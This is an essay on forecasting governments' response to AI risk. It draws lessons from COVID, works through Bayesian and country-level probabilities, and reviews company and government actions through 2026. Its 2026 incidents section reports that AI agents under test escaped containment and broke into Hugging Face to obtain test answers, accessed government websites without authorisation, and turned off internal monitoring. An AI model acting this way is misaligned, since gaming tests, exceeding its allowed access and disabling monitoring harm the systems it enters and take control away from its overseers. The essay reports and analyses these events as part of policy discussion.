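In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a long reply to Yudkowsky's case for expecting disaster, Christiano agreed that the world might well respond in a "totally unproductive way" even to an AI risk that everybody accepted. He called it "wishful thinking" to read a story of doom and conclude that people wouldn't let it happen. He also said that year that in 2019 he had been "50-50" on whether humanity would rise to such a challenge, and that COVID had lowered his confidence. He still expected a slow takeoff.

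Krakovna told Wei Dai that COVID had changed her views only slightly. She already thought institutions were fairly incompetent, so their performance only mildly surprised her.

How far COVID should change someone's forecast for AI depends on how alike the two cases are. In a made-up example, someone starts, like Christiano, at 50-50 on a competent response to AI. If the same abilities decide both cases, a world able to handle AI has a 30% chance of handling COVID as badly as ours did, and a world unable to handle AI has a 90% chance. If different abilities decide them, the chance is 60% for both worlds, so COVID is no evidence about AI.

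Let s be the probability that the same abilities decide both. A bad COVID response then had a probability of 0.6 − 0.3s in a world able to handle AI, and 0.6 + 0.3s in a world unable to. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives a new probability of 0.5 − 0.25s:

| Chance that the same abilities decide both cases (s) | Confidence in a competent AI response, after COVID |
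|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 20% | 45% |
| 50% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 25% |

These numbers are only illustrative. Krakovna and Shah were arguing about the value of s, since her parallels are reasons to raise it and his differences are reasons to lower it. Even someone who thinks the cases are entirely alike ends up at 25%, well short of certainty that governments will fail. The example also treats the whole pandemic as one bad result, but someone who found the speed of the vaccines as surprising as the failures could reasonably end up about where they started.

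### Competent governments and incompetent ones

The global average hides large differences between countries' early responses to COVID, as Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher who had watched governments make decisions from the inside, pointed out in reply to Christiano. He said these responses ranged from "highly incompetent", as in the United States, to "quite competent", as in Taiwan. Taiwan began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and recorded seven COVID deaths by the end of 2020. Kulveit put a good early response 1 to 2 standard deviations above the median. He concluded that failure is not inevitable and that sensible responses are "within human reach".

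If the quality of government responses follows a normal curve, about 16% of governments are more than one standard deviation above average and about 2% are more than two. With some 195 countries, that means about 4 to 31 competent governments, depending on which cutoff is used. Kulveit also named Australia, Czechia, Vietnam, New Zealand and Iceland, a list compatible with either end of the range.

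The curve is a simplification, because governments don't act independently. Kulveit thought the typical government responds to a new crisis by copying another government, so a single good or bad example could spread. It is also hard to agree on which governments did well. Other readers argued about Australia, which by mid-2022 had lost 364 people per million to COVID, against 3,015 in the United States, but had also stopped its citizens from leaving the country. One reader pointed out that judging by deaths alone would make the Chinese government the most responsible in the world.

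Kulveit claimed only that these countries did well early on. Czechia ordered everyone to cover their faces in March 2020 and had a mild spring, but a year later it had one of the highest death rates in the world. A slow takeoff would require governments to stay competent for years.

*How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, a later forum post, gives the opposite advice, to forecast the median response and ignore the best and the worst. This is sensible for predicting what a typical country will do, but less helpful if a few unusual countries decide the outcome.

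Another reader replied to Kulveit that AI is a harder problem. The reader argued that Taiwan had been through SARS, while no country has had a similar experience with AI. People can also picture how a virus spreads, masks and closed borders are small measures compared with what AI might require, and a virus cannot think of ways around them. Kulveit answered that many policymakers still did not understand exponential growth a year into the pandemic, so the danger was less intuitive than it seemed. He also thought governments might take AI more seriously because, unlike COVID, it could threaten the state itself. In his experience, it mattered a great deal whether politicians had an adviser who understood the problem when they panicked, and he thought that could go better with AI.

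If AI is even one standard deviation harder to handle than COVID-19, a good response would lie 2 to 3 standard deviations above the median. About 2% to 0.1% of governments would manage that, which is about four countries at best and probably none at worst.

It then matters whether one competent government is enough or every capable one has to act. Suppose that five countries could build AGI and that each has the same chance of responding well, independently of the others:

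| Chance for each country | At least one responds well | All five respond well |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | practically 0% |
| 16% | 58% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 59% |

In the pandemic, one good government could do a lot by itself. Taiwan and New Zealand closed their borders and kept most of their people safe while other countries failed. But deciding not to build AGI doesn't protect a country from an AGI built elsewhere. One government might still be enough if it had a large lead or controlled something everyone else needed. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only supplier of the machines that make the most advanced chips. Otherwise, the outcome would depend on what other governments did too. Arnold expected a similar situation among companies, with several reaching similar technology about two years before the crucial moment, some of them as cautious as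 New Zealand and others unable to slow down.

Shah was more hopeful about getting everyone to act. He told Arnold that he would put the chance of extinction in a slow takeoff below 80%, and probably below 50%, just because people could agree not to build powerful AI if alignment turned out to be impossible. A treaty would make the countries' choices depend on one another, so the table is too pessimistic about that case. But Shah assumed people would know alignment was impossible. They are more likely to face a disputed risk, with some experts saying the latest methods work well enough and companies eager to believe them. Agreement would then be much harder, and the long argument over whether COVID was airborne is a discouraging precedent.

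## How governments and AI companies have responded as AI became more capable

### AI in the economy

The first of the four claims, that AI will be visibly powerful for a while without being fatal, has held up so far. OpenAI said in September 2026 that 1.2 billion people were using its products each week. In an October review of old AI forecasts, the writer Benjamin Todd put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. At the start of the year, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $650 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres and chips.

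These sums are still small beside the world economy, which produces roughly $120 trillion a year. In Christiano's slow takeoff, growth would have to rise from about 3% to 19%, adding about $19 trillion of extra output in the first year. The two companies' revenue is about half a percent of that extra output. Revenue is a crude measure of what AI adds to output, but it would have to understate AI's contribution by a factor of nearly 200 to make up the difference.

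Yudkowsky's tentative guess that AGI would kill everyone before self-driving cars went on sale looks wrong, although a strict reader could say that the test is a car that anyone can buy and that drives itself anywhere. His broader forecast of ordinary growth right up to the end has done better so far. Neither result shows how fast takeoff will be, because a boom of this size could come before a slow takeoff or a fast one.

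### Warning shots and gain-of-function research

People have noticed AI, but there has been no month when everyone noticed at once. In a 2024 talk at a forecasting conference, *What will March 2020 for AI look like?*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that in March 2020 every chief executive and world leader understood that COVID was the main thing happening. Ordinary people also had to respond from the first day, he said, because the virus could infect them and lockdowns changed how they lived. He could not see what AI would require people to do, at least immediately. He thought the Wuhan lockdown was a more serious warning about COVID than ChatGPT was about AI. An audience member added that AI companies have a reason to release their products gradually, so that nobody reacts. If so, the gradual progress that makes a takeoff survivable could also keep people from reacting to it.

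In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), Nate Soares, writing as So8res, doubted that even a real shock would help much. He said he had told effective altruists in early 2021 to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. He argued that banning gain-of-function research should have been far easier than restraining AI, because governments often pay for the laboratories, only a few researchers badly want to do the work, and a pandemic had just killed millions. AI has enormous economic forces behind it, and the argument that it will end in catastrophe is more abstract. Yet by his account, he and his allies had accomplished "approximately nothing". Congress had also dropped most of a $30 billion plan to prepare for future pandemics.

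He had some sympathy for the objection that effective altruists were new to pandemic policy and would have more senior advisers in government by the time AI became dangerous. But he thought anyone relying on this had to explain why sensible people would have so much more influence in 2041 than in 2021.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, answered that a government can fail at one thing and succeed at something harder, because governments are "big and diverse and crazy". Even so, he suggested only about a 10% chance of sane behaviour on AGI. A commenter called Mau gave the example of nuclear weapons, arguing that limiting their spread must have been harder than banning gain-of-function research would be, because many countries had strong reasons to want them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do.

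This refutes the inference from "they failed at the easy thing" to "they will fail at the hard thing", but it is weaker evidence about AI itself. Another commenter, LawrenceC, pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted few nuclear powers and could pressure their allies, while AI is useful and hugely profitable. Kaj Sotala recalled research by the philosopher Anders Sandberg, who found that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them.

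Soares posted his argument on 6 October 2022. The next day, the US government announced broad limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. It had never tried such a large and costly intervention with gain-of-function research, but officials were worried about China's military, not about losing control of AI. They have since loosened the limits.

American policy on gain-of-function research has gone back and forth. In the summer of 2014 federal laboratories mishandled samples of anthrax and bird flu. Nobody died, but that October the government stopped funding gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and set up a panel to review risky proposals, which examined only a handful. After the pandemic began, there was no new halt until President Trump's order of May 2025, which gave officials 120 days to write new rules. The National Institutes of Health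 suspended dozens of projects that summer, but officials missed the September deadline for the rules.

The 2014 pause counts against Soares's argument and Yudkowsky's example of the small plane, because minor accidents led to a restriction within months. The May 2025 order shows that the pandemic also changed policy. But the order came five years late, applies to one country and does not forbid privately funded work. It relies on withholding federal grants, which OpenAI and its rivals do not need. Soares's argument is therefore weaker on whether governments will act at all, but about as strong as before on whether they will act in time.

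Several people who replied to him had never expected much from governments. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, and Rohin Shah both said they mainly hoped a warning shot would change what AI companies did. Thomas Larsen thought a warning shot had less than a 10% chance of happening. If one did happen, he gave an 80% chance of much more effort going into alignment, and then a 70% chance that this would be enough, for a total of less than 6%. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, thought a warning shot was 75% likely. He then gave 50% to having a good plan ready, 35% to having the influence to carry it out and only 5% to the plan making the difference between catastrophe and a good future, for a total of about 0.7%. They disagreed most about whether a warning shot would come and how much it would help, and the summer of 2026 provided some evidence on both.

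### The governments of 2023

Governments at first responded better than pessimists had expected. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in April 2023 the British government announced a £100 million AI taskforce. Ministers modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020, which had recruited outsiders, bypassed the usual bureaucracy and ordered COVID vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. The government turned the AI taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute's staff test new models for dangerous abilities, often before release, but they need the companies' cooperation and cannot stop a model from coming out.

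The AI taskforce could not fully imitate the Vaccine Taskforce, which could buy a solution because drug companies were competing to make one. Nobody sells a reliable way to align an AGI, so the AI taskforce became an organisation for measuring the danger. The American vaccine programme was a triumph, but testing and delivery were bungled. This led Patel to suspect that a government can pay close attention to only one thing at a time, and he asked what that should be for AI.

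In an online discussion in 2023, someone who was apparently Ngo wrote that "doomers" had been "far too pessimistic about governance" before ChatGPT. He said he had predicted this, and that they should now doubt some of their other views, such as their confidence in a fast takeoff. A respondent admitted having been wrong to think that AI would look like business as usual, and resolved to trust Yudkowsky's rhetoric less when it came without a clear model. But the respondent thought it was too early to say how much pessimism had been right, because governments might still do something catastrophically counterproductive.

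Soares was also somewhat surprised, but not very encouraged. In Habryka and Soares' *How much to update on recent AI governance moves?* (2023), he said news of the new institutions had perhaps doubled his odds of a good outcome, "from ~0% to ~0%". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought regulation might delay AI by ten years even if governments never understood the danger, since they slow down so many other industries without a good reason. Soares replied that a regulator usually needs decades, and sometimes a disaster or two, to get from "requires paperwork" to "effectively illegal".

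Soares drew a comparison with the uranium committee that President Roosevelt set up in October 1939, after a warning letter signed by Albert Einstein. The committee achieved little, but within three years the United States had begun the Manhattan Project. Soares did not expect AI policy to go the same way, though he said he would not be terribly surprised if governments became serious by his standards within three years.

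Those three years ended in November 2026. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about their largest models and the results of safety tests, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The European Union and California have made some progress. The EU began applying rules to general-purpose models in August 2025, and since January 2026 a California law has required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. These laws cover the development of AI as well as its sale, so they address the gap Yudkowsky pointed out in his argument from regulation. But they mostly require companies to assess and disclose risks, which is still closer to the uranium committee than to the Manhattan Project.

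### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the legal complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the company's investigators concluded that they were trying to get the answers to the test. Over the next two months, Anthropic, Google and Meta also reported that some of their models had entered outside systems during tests.

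The incident was about as good a warning shot as one could design, because AI systems did something plainly dangerous that nobody had asked for, the damage was limited, and the company admitted it.

OpenAI reacted first, immediately stopping its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.

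The company had previously monitored only the work it considered riskiest. It extended this monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models used tools, which used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging something. If the alert was among the most serious, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The two periods add up to about an hour, while the break-in at Hugging Face had lasted about 60 hours.

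OpenAI paused training again on 20 September, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and in some cases accessed government websites without authorisation. A week later it delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). OpenAI ended the second pause on 1 October and released a later version of the model in November.

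This partly supports Hubinger and Shah. The warning shot changed a company's behaviour within days, and the company worked on the source of the danger, which was how it trained and contained its strongest models. Two pauses and a shelved product cost it real money. The response was also quick by the standards of a takeoff lasting years, given Shah's point about longer decision times.

It is much more doubtful that the response was large enough. The two pauses add up to about 25 days. Between the pauses, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI took this as a reason to strengthen safeguards on release rather than to withhold Astra. Larsen had expected a warning shot to make OpenAI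 move most of its resources into alignment research, and Habryka offered to bet against that. A fifth of some computing power is far less than Larsen expected.

The safeguards are also unfinished. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) proposed requiring developers to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally they would produce a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries, but the company called this an "aspirational north star". By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company was running frontier training without live internet access and could cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That order depends on someone noticing a problem, and OpenAI had reported in October that agents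 inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off.

OpenAI's competitors did not pause with it. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued in August that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. By 9 September, Anthropic had disclosed four break-ins by its models. Yudkowsky had predicted that the people running a dangerous system might get scared and stop while somebody else carried on, and this is roughly what happened for two weeks in August.

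### Calls for a slowdown, and what governments did

Alarm spread from one company to others, though mostly as requests. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and others backed him. In November Amodei proposed a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. OpenAI also urged governments to act. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it made detailed proposals on cybersecurity and promised proposals on pacing "soon".

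| | Done since July 2026 | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | OpenAI's two pauses, delayed model and tighter monitoring | Waiting periods between models, outside testing, agreed limits on capability |
| Governments | California's lawsuit, which no court has decided | A US ban on superintelligent AI, Britain's international compact |

The companies may sincerely want regulation, since industries rarely ask for rules this strict, and companies afraid of being overtaken need a government to hold everyone back at once. They may also be asking for a law because that is easier than stopping. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would be writing rules to suit themselves. Both explanations can be true, but only a law that binds all the companies would show whether their support for regulation was sincere.

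California went furthest among governments. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November, 118 days after the company disclosed the break-in. He accuses it of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, a claim courts have long applied to problems such as blocked roads and foul smoke. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them, as Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

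Bonta also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but told the public about only 27. The state learned about the others because it had the power to ask. Yudkowsky had worried that an AI would hide its abilities while the danger was still survivable. If Bonta is right, the company itself may have kept most of the evidence from the public.

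The suit rightly targets training and testing rather than products. Xinhua reports a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. It would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, if the court counted each of 80 incidents once, and $5 billion if it counted each of a million misled customers. The court's orders could matter more than the fines, but they would bind only OpenAI, and a case like this can take years. An OpenAI spokesman complained to Boone that the state was singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and a lawsuit against one company can't fix a problem that widespread.

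In September, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. This response would be large enough and would address the source of the danger, but the bill has not become law and would not apply to AI built in other countries.

Britain's plan is meant to fill that gap. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the country would use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Burnham has indicated that these international principles should come before a British law on AI. Disclosure and independent checks would address weaknesses that the Hugging Face break-in exposed, and agreeing on them before a catastrophe would be better than what governments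 managed with COVID. But the compact is also close to the unenforced statement of safety principles that Shulman described in 2021. His forecast would be wrong if the compact gave inspectors the right to enter a company's data centres, or set a penalty for refusing them.
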